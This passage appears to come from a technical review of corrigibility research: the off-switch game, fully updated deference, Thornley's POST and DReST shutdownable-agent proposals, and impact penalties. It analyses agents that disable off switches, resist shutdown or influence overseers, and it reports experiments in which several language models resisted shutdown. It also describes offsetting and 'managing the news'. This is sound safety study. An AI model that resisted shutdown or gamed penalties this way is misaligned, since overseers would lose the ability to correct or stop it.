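Other researchers have proposed remedies that don't require checked answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the score distribution to decide how far to trust high scores, although Gui and colleagues lacked the data to compare it with their own method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when a model makes rare answers far more common. In the example with scores above a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6, compared with a KL divergence of 0.00015. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting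 the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise, but this doesn't show which high-scoring answers are good.

### Letting a person decide

An agent that is unsure what an action is worth can also ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the simplest case. A robot wants to maximize a person's utility but is unsure of the utility U of a certain action. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. A person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so the gain from waiting is

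gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose U is equally likely to be 30 or −10, like Risky's total without discounting. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, because the person prevents the loss.

A robot that has replaced U by its mean of 10 calculates no gain from waiting, because max(10, 0) is also 10. It is indifferent between acting and waiting if it assumes the person will make no mistake. But if it assigns a 1 per cent chance to her switching it off by mistake, the expected value of waiting is 9.9, less than the 10 from acting, so it disables the switch.

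Both robots choose by comparing single expected utilities. The first compares 15 with 10 and is right to wait. The second chooses wrongly because it collapses too early, averaging over U before working out how the person would respond to each possible U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent in a Markov decision process can usually replace a distribution over reward functions with its average and behave exactly the same. This is true only if the agent can't learn more about its reward, and here the robot can learn more from the person at the off switch.

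The robot must also expect her decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 5. A robot that expects her decision not to depend on U therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone, however unsure it is about U.

### How much doubt and how much skill

People make mistakes too. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever U is, waiting is worth

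0.5 × (1 − e) × 30 + 0.5 × e × (−10) = 15 − 20e

so it stops paying at e = 0.25. The same limit applies once she has asked the robot to stop. With e = 0.1, her request raises the probability that U is −10 from 50 to 90 per cent, and the average of U falls from 10 to −6, so the robot should obey. With e = 0.25 the average falls only to 0, and the robot no longer has a reason to obey or to refuse.

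Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(U) the rate at which it rises with U. Then

gain = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to U. With a mean of 10 and a person who never errs, the gain is 4.0 if σ = 20 but only 0.04 if σ = 5. A robot with the narrower belief would gain only if the person were nearly perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the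 toddler an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first sends information about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch. Designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about U makes worse decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions to choose from. Obedience can also lead to worse results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and others which found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions.

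### When the robot's hypotheses are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument works only if the possibilities the robot considers include the true one. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of robots that maximize a person's reward without knowing what it is.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

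The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and has not reduced that uncertainty to a single number. But the two values it considers possible for the risky action, 2 and 54, are both greater than 0, so the formula gives it no gain from waiting. It takes the action and ignores an order to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5. Since no other case can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

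Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The person gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The rule is easier to verify than a complete set of beliefs about human values, but it fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the person can give the order. Carey's conclusion seems right for an off switch meant as a last resort, because people need it most when the designers have made a mistake without knowing it.

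People may not have a single precise utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI system must represent both gaps in human preferences and its own uncertainty about those preferences. For example, a woman torn between law and music may have no ranking of the two. If a robot considers only hypotheses that rank all the options, none of them will describe her, and the robot will treat her hesitation as noise around a ranking that doesn't exist.

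### An agent that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the person in their game is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn U for itself and then decide. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time, while the robot could judge U with a 2 per cent error rate after studying people for a while. Waiting for her decision is worth 15 − 20 × 0.1 = 13, and deciding for itself after studying is worth 15 − 20 × 0.02 = 14.6. A robot that foresees this also has a reason to avoid being shut down before it has finished studying.

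Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and his research centre at Berkeley. Its example is an AI system that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of their favourite colour. The system would consult people about the colour, but once it learned the answer, it would have no reason to let them stop it.

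The designers also cannot keep the system in doubt permanently. The system has a reason to defer to people only if their behaviour reveals what they want, and in that case it eventually learns all it can from that behaviour. Any doubt that no observation can remove makes no difference to the system's choices, because it would choose the same way using the average of the distribution. By its own standards, it is then not too early to replace the distribution with that average.

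Defenders reply that the robot with the 2 per cent error rate harms nobody, because it proceeds when U is 30, stops when U is −10, and overrules the person mostly when she is mistaken. If its prior gave the truth a reasonable probability, a system that has learned everything it can is probably right, and shutting it down would make people worse off. On this view the paperclip example is another case of Carey's objection, because the system never considered that people might not want paperclips. A participant in the forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that doubt about utility matters only while there is something left to learn, but does not find fully updated deference a compelling objection.

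This reply explains the source of the danger but doesn't remove it. Nobody knows how to write a prior that would reliably lead a very capable system to the right values. If designers could write one, they would hardly need an off switch. Without it, they would have to rely on the switch in exactly the cases where the system's estimates give it no reason to leave the switch alone. The system's uncertainty can still help as long as people have information about their own preferences that the system lacks.

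Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that even a confident agent may have reason to obey an urgent request to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Suppose an agent believes that continuing has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 30 and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value is 19.7, so the agent continues if no one asks it to stop. If a person who errs 10 per cent of the time asks it to stop, the probability of disaster rises to 8.3 per cent and the expected value falls to −56. An agent that had stored only the expected value of 19.7 could not make this calculation.

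Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects such agents to resist must explain why they would be badly confused about what people want, or why they wouldn't care. Carey's sign error could explain the confusion. His faulty robot gives the loss of 50 a probability of zero, which no request, however urgent, can raise.

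## Shutdown and the length of an agent's future

Carey's faulty robot ignores an order to stop because it is wrong about what people want. Some researchers therefore look for a way to make an agent accept shutdown even if its beliefs and goals are bad. They focus on how the agent values its *trajectory length*, the number of steps it runs before it shuts down.

### Why an ordinary agent cares about the off switch

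An action can change how long the agent is likely to run, and also how much it achieves in a run of a given length. Expected utility combines the two:

EU(a) = Σ P(l | a) u(a, l)

Here P(l | a) is the probability that action a leads to a run of length l, and u(a, l) is the average utility of a when the run has that length. The agent can raise this sum by doing better work or by making the more valuable lengths more likely.

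Suppose an agent's operators may switch it off early. If it leaves the off switch alone, it has a 50 per cent chance of a long run. A short run is worth 2 and a long run 10. Blocking the switch raises the chance of a long run to 90 per cent but uses resources worth 1 in either case. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and blocking it has 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so the agent blocks it. The agent doesn't need a desire to survive to make this choice, because a long run gives it more time to pursue its goal. If short runs were worth more, it would have a similar reason to get itself switched off.

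In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result of this kind. It concerns *shutdown-influencing states*, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The theorem has six assumptions, which Thorstad restates:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Menu-independence | The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available |
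| Transitivity | The same as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom |
| Monotonicity | A higher chance of the better of two lotteries is at least as good as a lower one |
| Indifference to indifferent shifts | Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its own later choices and uses them to evaluate its present options |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent does not mind tampering with the button as such, only what results |

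Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between short and long runs. A designer could try to create one by adding a bonus of 8 to short runs, so that both lengths are worth 10. But Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that if the agent's preferences are complete, finding a way to earn even slightly more in long runs gives it a reason to prevent the press again.

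### No preference between different lengths

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. He proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose at random. For example, a POST agent that makes paperclips always picks five paperclips over four if both runs last two steps. But it chooses at random between a two-step run that makes five paperclips and a ten-step run that makes 5,000. Someone torn between law and music would take the law job if the salary rose far enough, but no improvement is large enough to give a POST agent a preference between runs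 of different lengths.

POST's main attraction as a safeguard is that it does not require the agent's other preferences to be good. Thornley also expects it to be easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown. To train that aversion, a trainer has to get many distinctions right, such as that avoiding shutdown by deceiving the user counts as resisting but avoiding it by satisfying her does not. Training for POST relies instead on the length of a run, which anyone can observe.

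### From POST to fixed odds

POST covers choices between outcomes that are certain, but real actions lead to lotteries over outcomes. Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give positive probability to the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Leaving the switch alone and blocking it are same-length lotteries, because each has some chance of leading to a short run and some chance of leading to a long one.

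He first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length ones. This takes three further conditions. An agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Its preferences must not form a cycle. And if it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths overlap only partly, it must also prefer an option that is better in nearly every state of the world and worse in none. Thornley shows that this last kind of preference would produce a cycle. In his example there are three equally likely states, and two out of three counts as "nearly every":

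| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the one below it in two states, and in the remaining state the two runs have different lengths, so neither is better. But F is better than A in the same way, which completes the cycle. With more states, the same argument works for stricter readings of "nearly every".

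The next condition, *Neutrality*, concerns whether an agent will give something up to change probabilities. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick a customer's free flavour, and she has no preference between the flavours. She would not bribe the staff to make one more likely. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, and Neutrality applies this to trajectory lengths. A neutral agent always chooses X over a same-length lottery Y if X is at least as good at every length and better at some length. Leaving the switch alone is worth 2 instead of 1 in a short run and 10 instead of 9 in a long one, so a neutral agent leaves it alone.

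Neutrality gives no answer when each option is better at a different length. For example, an agent that manages money can earn $1 now and nothing later, or invest and earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better in a short run, by 1 to 0, and investing is better in a long run, by 3 to 1. To cover such cases, Thornley derives *Neutrality+*, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

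Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y)

The sum runs over the same finite set of lengths for both lotteries, and uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given a run of length l. The sum does not weight the lengths by their probabilities. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

This step requires transitivity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length and a weak form of independence. It also requires a common scale for the different lengths. Trainers can set one by making the agent indifferent between two lotteries. Both give even odds of a short or a long run, but one adds a dollar to the short run and the other adds a dollar to the long run. A dollar then counts equally at both lengths.

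The money example shows how the proof works. Investing is worth 0 at the short length and 3 at the long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to a lottery with even odds of the two lengths and values of 0 and 2.8. On the common scale, the agent doesn't mind moving 1.3 from the long length to the short one, which gives a lottery with values of 1.3 and 1.5. By Neutrality again, it prefers this new lottery to taking the dollar, which is worth 1 at either length. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

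If the trainers make a dollar in a short run count half as much as one in a long run, the agent acts as if short runs were half as likely. Neutrality+ thus amounts to maximizing expected utility with fixed odds for the lengths, whatever the action does to the real odds. With even odds, it reverses the choice about the off switch:

| Action | Worth if short | Worth if long | Real chance of a long run | Expected utility | Value at fixed even odds |
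|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| Block the switch | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 | 5 |

The agent would also prefer to leave the switch alone under any other fixed odds, always by a margin of 1. It may know that blocking makes a long run more likely, but this knowledge doesn't affect its choice.

### A value for each length

An agent that stored only the expected utilities of 6 and 8.2 could not follow this rule. Suppose a third action leaves the switch alone and improves the agent's work, so that a short run is worth 4.2 and a long one 12.2, at even odds. Its expected utility is 8.2, the same as that of blocking the switch. At fixed even odds, however, this action is worth 8.2 and blocking is worth 5, so the agent could not calculate both values from 8.2 alone.

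Even with the real odds, an agent can't recover the value at fixed odds from the average alone. Suppose a long run has a 90 per cent chance. Values of 1 for a short run and 9 for a long one average 8.2, and so do values of 10 and 8, but at even odds the first pair is worth 5 and the second 9. A return distribution has the same problem unless each return carries a label for the length of the run. The agent has to keep a separate value for every length until it has replaced the real odds with the fixed ones, because collapsing them into an average earlier loses information it needs.

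Within each trajectory length, the agent still compares actions by their ordinary averages. Thornley gives the example of a rubbish-collecting robot that must cross a busy road. He counts only a particular signal as shutdown, so being hit by a car does not change the trajectory length. Suppose the signal will come at step 5 whatever the robot does. Crossing at once gives the robot an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, an average of 2, while waiting for a gap earns 3, so the robot waits. It can therefore avoid damage without resisting shutdown by its operators.

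### Ways around the fixed odds

A neutral agent may still resist shutdown if it gives up nothing by doing so. Thornley thinks such cases are rare, because resisting nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. He gives the exception of an agent that builds a factory on top of the only off switch because that is the most convenient site. Having several separate switches would make such accidents unlikely to matter.

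The agent also has a subtler way to gain. It ignores the chance of a long run, but it can still change which events happen in long runs. Nate Soares and colleagues described this problem, called *managing the news*, in 2015. In a version of Thornley's example, an agent will soon receive good or bad news, with equal probability. After bad news it always runs long and earns 2. After good news it usually shuts down early with 2, but one time in five it runs long and earns 5. The average value of a long run is therefore

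(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5

Now suppose the agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only after good news, which raises the chance of a long run in that case to four in five. The average value of a long run becomes

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 3.33

Short runs are still worth 2, so a Neutrality+ agent builds the robot if it gives up nothing by doing so. But after good news arrives, the same agent would not give up anything to resist shutdown. Its preferences before and after the news are inconsistent, and Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents therefore violate the independence axiom.

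His main answer is that such preparations have a cost. In this example, with the two lengths weighted equally, any cost above about 0.42 deters the agent. He adds that the agent would choose the least costly method even if it were obvious, because it does not care that discovery would lead to early shutdown. Operators would then have a good chance of noticing. This is reassuring when preparations have a high cost, but less so when an agent can change its own future behaviour at little cost and without anyone seeing.

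### Training agents to randomize

Ordinary rewards are a poor way to train POST because, as with rock, paper and scissors, they cannot make random choice the only optimal policy for an agent that sees the full state. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, avoid this by having the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering earlier rounds. Their reward function, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST), pays less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

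λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two rounds were both short. In the third round, collecting everything available earns 0.9 in a short run and 1.11 in a long one. Since the agent can't tell which length it has used more, its best policy is to pick each length half the time and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does both.

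They tested this in a small grid where a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The *neutrality* score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Ten DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as ten agents with an ordinary reward.

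The researchers trained and tested these agents on the same grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) checked whether the behaviour carries over to new tasks. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 new descriptions.

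| Test | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grid, same as in training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| New grids, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| New grids, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| New descriptions, language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary ones on new grids. With PPO, the ordinary agents had been more useful on the training grids, scoring 0.95 to DReST's 0.89. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomizing keeps an agent from fitting its training examples too closely. The language model took considerably longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

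The method also needs an estimate of m, which would be hard to calculate for complex tasks. In the earlier study, Thornley and colleagues left m out and varied how much more the agent could earn at one length than at the other. Even when it could earn ten times as much at one length, neutrality stayed above 0.5, the value for a split of about 89 to 11 between the two lengths. So a rough estimate of m may be enough.

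This is good evidence that training can make agents randomize between lengths in simple tasks, but it does not show that they will accept shutdown. One test by Cullen and colleagues comes closer. In an example prompt, the language model chooses whether to influence a human overseer. Leaving the overseer alone gives a 90 per cent chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of late shutdown with 46 coins. Influencing the overseer gives a 25 per cent chance of early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75 per cent chance of late shutdown with 30 coins. Influencing the overseer brings slightly more coins on average, 24.5 against 23.5. A neutral agent would always leave the overseer alone, because that brings more coins both if shutdown is early (21 against 8) and if it is late (46 against 30).

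Over 100 such prompts, the model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model did so 47 per cent of the time. The drop is large, but 47 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two options at random, and Neutrality requires zero. Cullen and colleagues leave direct tests of Neutrality+ to future work.

### Will agents ever face the choices that POST describes?

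Thornley argues that competent POST agents will not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, even though POST agents choose at random between different lengths. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never raise it, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length occurred. A competent agent therefore gives every length at least a tiny probability under every action. This means it only ever chooses between same-length lotteries, so Neutrality applies and the agent allows shutdown.

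But this reply also means that a deployed agent never faces the choices that POST is about. As Thornley notes, its preferences between the options it does face are complete. The gaps in its preferences matter only in training, where they are supposed to lead the agent to ignore the odds of different lengths later. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and the other conditions would ignore those odds, but not that an agent trained to randomize will come to satisfy the other conditions.

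The language model's 47 per cent is what we would expect if it had learned only to randomize whenever its options involve early and late shutdown. Each option in that test gave both lengths a positive probability, so randomizing was the wrong response. Thornley and colleagues expect more capable agents to do better, because an agent that willingly chooses at random between two lengths and then spends resources to change the odds is wasting them. Ordinary training should discourage such waste. One test of a small model can't refute this expectation, but no experiment supports it yet.

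Tiny probabilities also make the rule hard to apply. If an action leads to a long run one time in a hundred, only about one simulated run in a hundred can be used to estimate the value of a long run, yet at fixed even odds that estimate gets half the weight in the action's value. If an approximate model rounds the chance of a long run down to zero, the lotteries are no longer same-length, and the agent may choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it.

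### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the 2024 theorem shows shutdown to be a serious problem, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop gives the agent evidence of danger, and may also change which outcomes it prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will object to blocking the shutdown button once asked to stop, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The theorem alone therefore does not show that such an agent would resist shutdown.

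Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In some new situations, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. He replies that trained systems generalize, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

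Experiments give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three leading models they tested. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, since the tasks involved no significant harm.

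Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. His case therefore does not require that agents will probably resist. Trainers may reward the wrong behaviour, an agent may learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned. This is a good reason to want a backup, but how much performance to give up for it depends on how likely those failures are.

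Thorstad argues that POST gives up a lot. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough time to collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a DReST agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins. The DReST agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because the score is based only on the coins available at the chosen length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but reply that scoring total coins would reward the preference for longer runs that they want to avoid.

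Thorstad compares the agent to a tax evader who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that such reasoning fails for people because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas a POST agent has no corresponding preference between long and short runs. This shows that the agent is consistent by its own standards, but its user usually does prefer one length to the other, and she bears the loss.

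One of Thornley's own examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is not then shut down. Its chance of staying on is 99 per cent if it works and 1 per cent if it steals. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing yields a dollar more whether it is compared with working in the case where the agent is shut down or in the case where it stays on. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to count theft as bad. If the agent then places no value on the stolen $2, working is better in both cases, and the agent works. But someone has to notice each such fault before it can be corrected, and by then the first theft has already happened.

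## Side effects scored as a single penalty

Retraining an agent after its first theft doesn't undo the theft, and designers can't list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. A reward for carrying a box across a room, for example, doesn't depend on whether the agent breaks a vase in its path. Some researchers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for any change to the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

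With such an *impact penalty*, the agent's reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) − β × d(new state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state against which the agent's effects are measured, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The distance between the baseline and the current state is d, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it cannot break the eggs. Suppose instead that breaking either a vase or some eggs carries a penalty of 3. The agent walks around the vase if the detour reduces its reward by only 1, but it still breaks the eggs if the omelette gives a reward of 50.

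### Two measures of change

A simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, this measure is at its maximum, so a hundred broken vases score the same as one. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the agent might still want to reach:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

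Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x by the best route. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. An action that leaves it five steps away lowers its reachability by 0.22, and an action that makes it unreachable lowers it by 0.81. The successor measure, by contrast, counts visits under the agent's current policy.

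Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider the agent's ability to earn a set of *auxiliary* rewards instead of its ability to reach states. They call the method *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). In a version from 2020, the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action) |

where Qᵢ is the best achievable Q-value for the i-th of n auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight. The 2019 version divides the sum by the total of the Q-values for doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

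The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Spilled paint makes many goals in a factory harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue the goal people want. Designers can then correct its reward before it does permanent damage.

### What the average hides

Suppose an agent has ten abilities, and each is worth 10 if it does nothing. With λ = 1, four very different actions get the same AUP penalty:

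| Action | AUP penalty | Penalty if only losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy one ability | 1 | 1 |
| Lower all ten by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise all ten by 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise five by 1 and lower five by 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A factory owner might accept a slight slowdown of all ten machines but not the loss of one. If the agent keeps only the average change, she can't tell these outcomes apart later. Squaring each change before averaging would give the first two actions different scores, 10 and 1, but the second and third would still tie. Weighting the machines differently would help only if the designer knew beforehand which ones the owner needs most.

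The penalty also leaves out risk, because each Q-value is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise an ability from 10 to 20 and to lower it from 10 to 0. The Q-value stays at 10, so the penalty is zero. Measuring the size of the change in each outcome before averaging would give 10. This is an early collapse, because the outcomes are averaged before the absolute value is taken.

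In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and another releases 3 tonnes of oxygen, with equal output. Any positive weight on the penalty makes the agent choose the toxic reaction, until the weight is so high that the plant stops. They add that an agent should remove carbon dioxide from the air if it finds a free way to do so while doing its job, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

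Turner and colleagues deliberately count gains as well as losses in the AUP penalty, so that it discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so hiding raises all its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, hiding would incur no penalty. Supporters of AUP also want to discourage agents from acquiring money or influence, which help with almost any goal. But the absolute value also penalizes gains from a cleaner factory, and doesn't distinguish them from gains made by hiding or acquiring wealth.

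Other failures come from the choice of auxiliary goals, and no way of combining the scores would prevent them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects only the agent's own options. A robot that changes the lock on a house and keeps the only key can still do nearly everything it could do before, but the residents can't get in.

### Choosing the baseline

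The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues show its weakness in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, some states can never be reached again, and the agent incurs a penalty. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with the food.

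A second baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi there too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. If the penalty is 3 per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase intact adds up to a penalty of 45. To avoid this penalty, the agent can collect the 50 and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing an earlier effect like this is called *offsetting*.

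Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise* baseline to prevent this. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and doing nothing afterwards adds no penalty.

But doing nothing isn't always a sensible reference. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

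Doing nothing is also a poor baseline in a chaotic world, where almost any movement eventually changes the weather. Almost every action then counts as a large deviation from the single future predicted if the agent does nothing, and a penalty heavy enough to matter stops the agent from acting. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested in 2017 that an agent should compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without its action instead of two particular futures. If rain is equally likely either way, the agent is no longer penalized for changing which day it rains. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put this into practice.

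### Effects that come later

When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase doesn't break until it hits the ground. By then it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so there is no difference from the stepwise baseline. The penalty therefore has to apply when the agent lets go, which requires predicting that the vase will break.

A Q-value measures long-run reward on the assumption that the agent will act well later. Turner and colleagues show how this assumption can hide an effect. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent can disable its off switch now or one step later. The Q-value for doing nothing now is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it at once is only 1. If the comparison were with being switched off, the penalty would be 250.

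The remedy is to simulate the future in which the agent does nothing more after its action, and compare it with the future in which the agent does nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later step, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps with discounting. Lindner and colleagues object that these simulations can exaggerate the harm of an action that needs a follow-up. For instance, an agent that jumps does nothing in the simulation to prepare for its landing.

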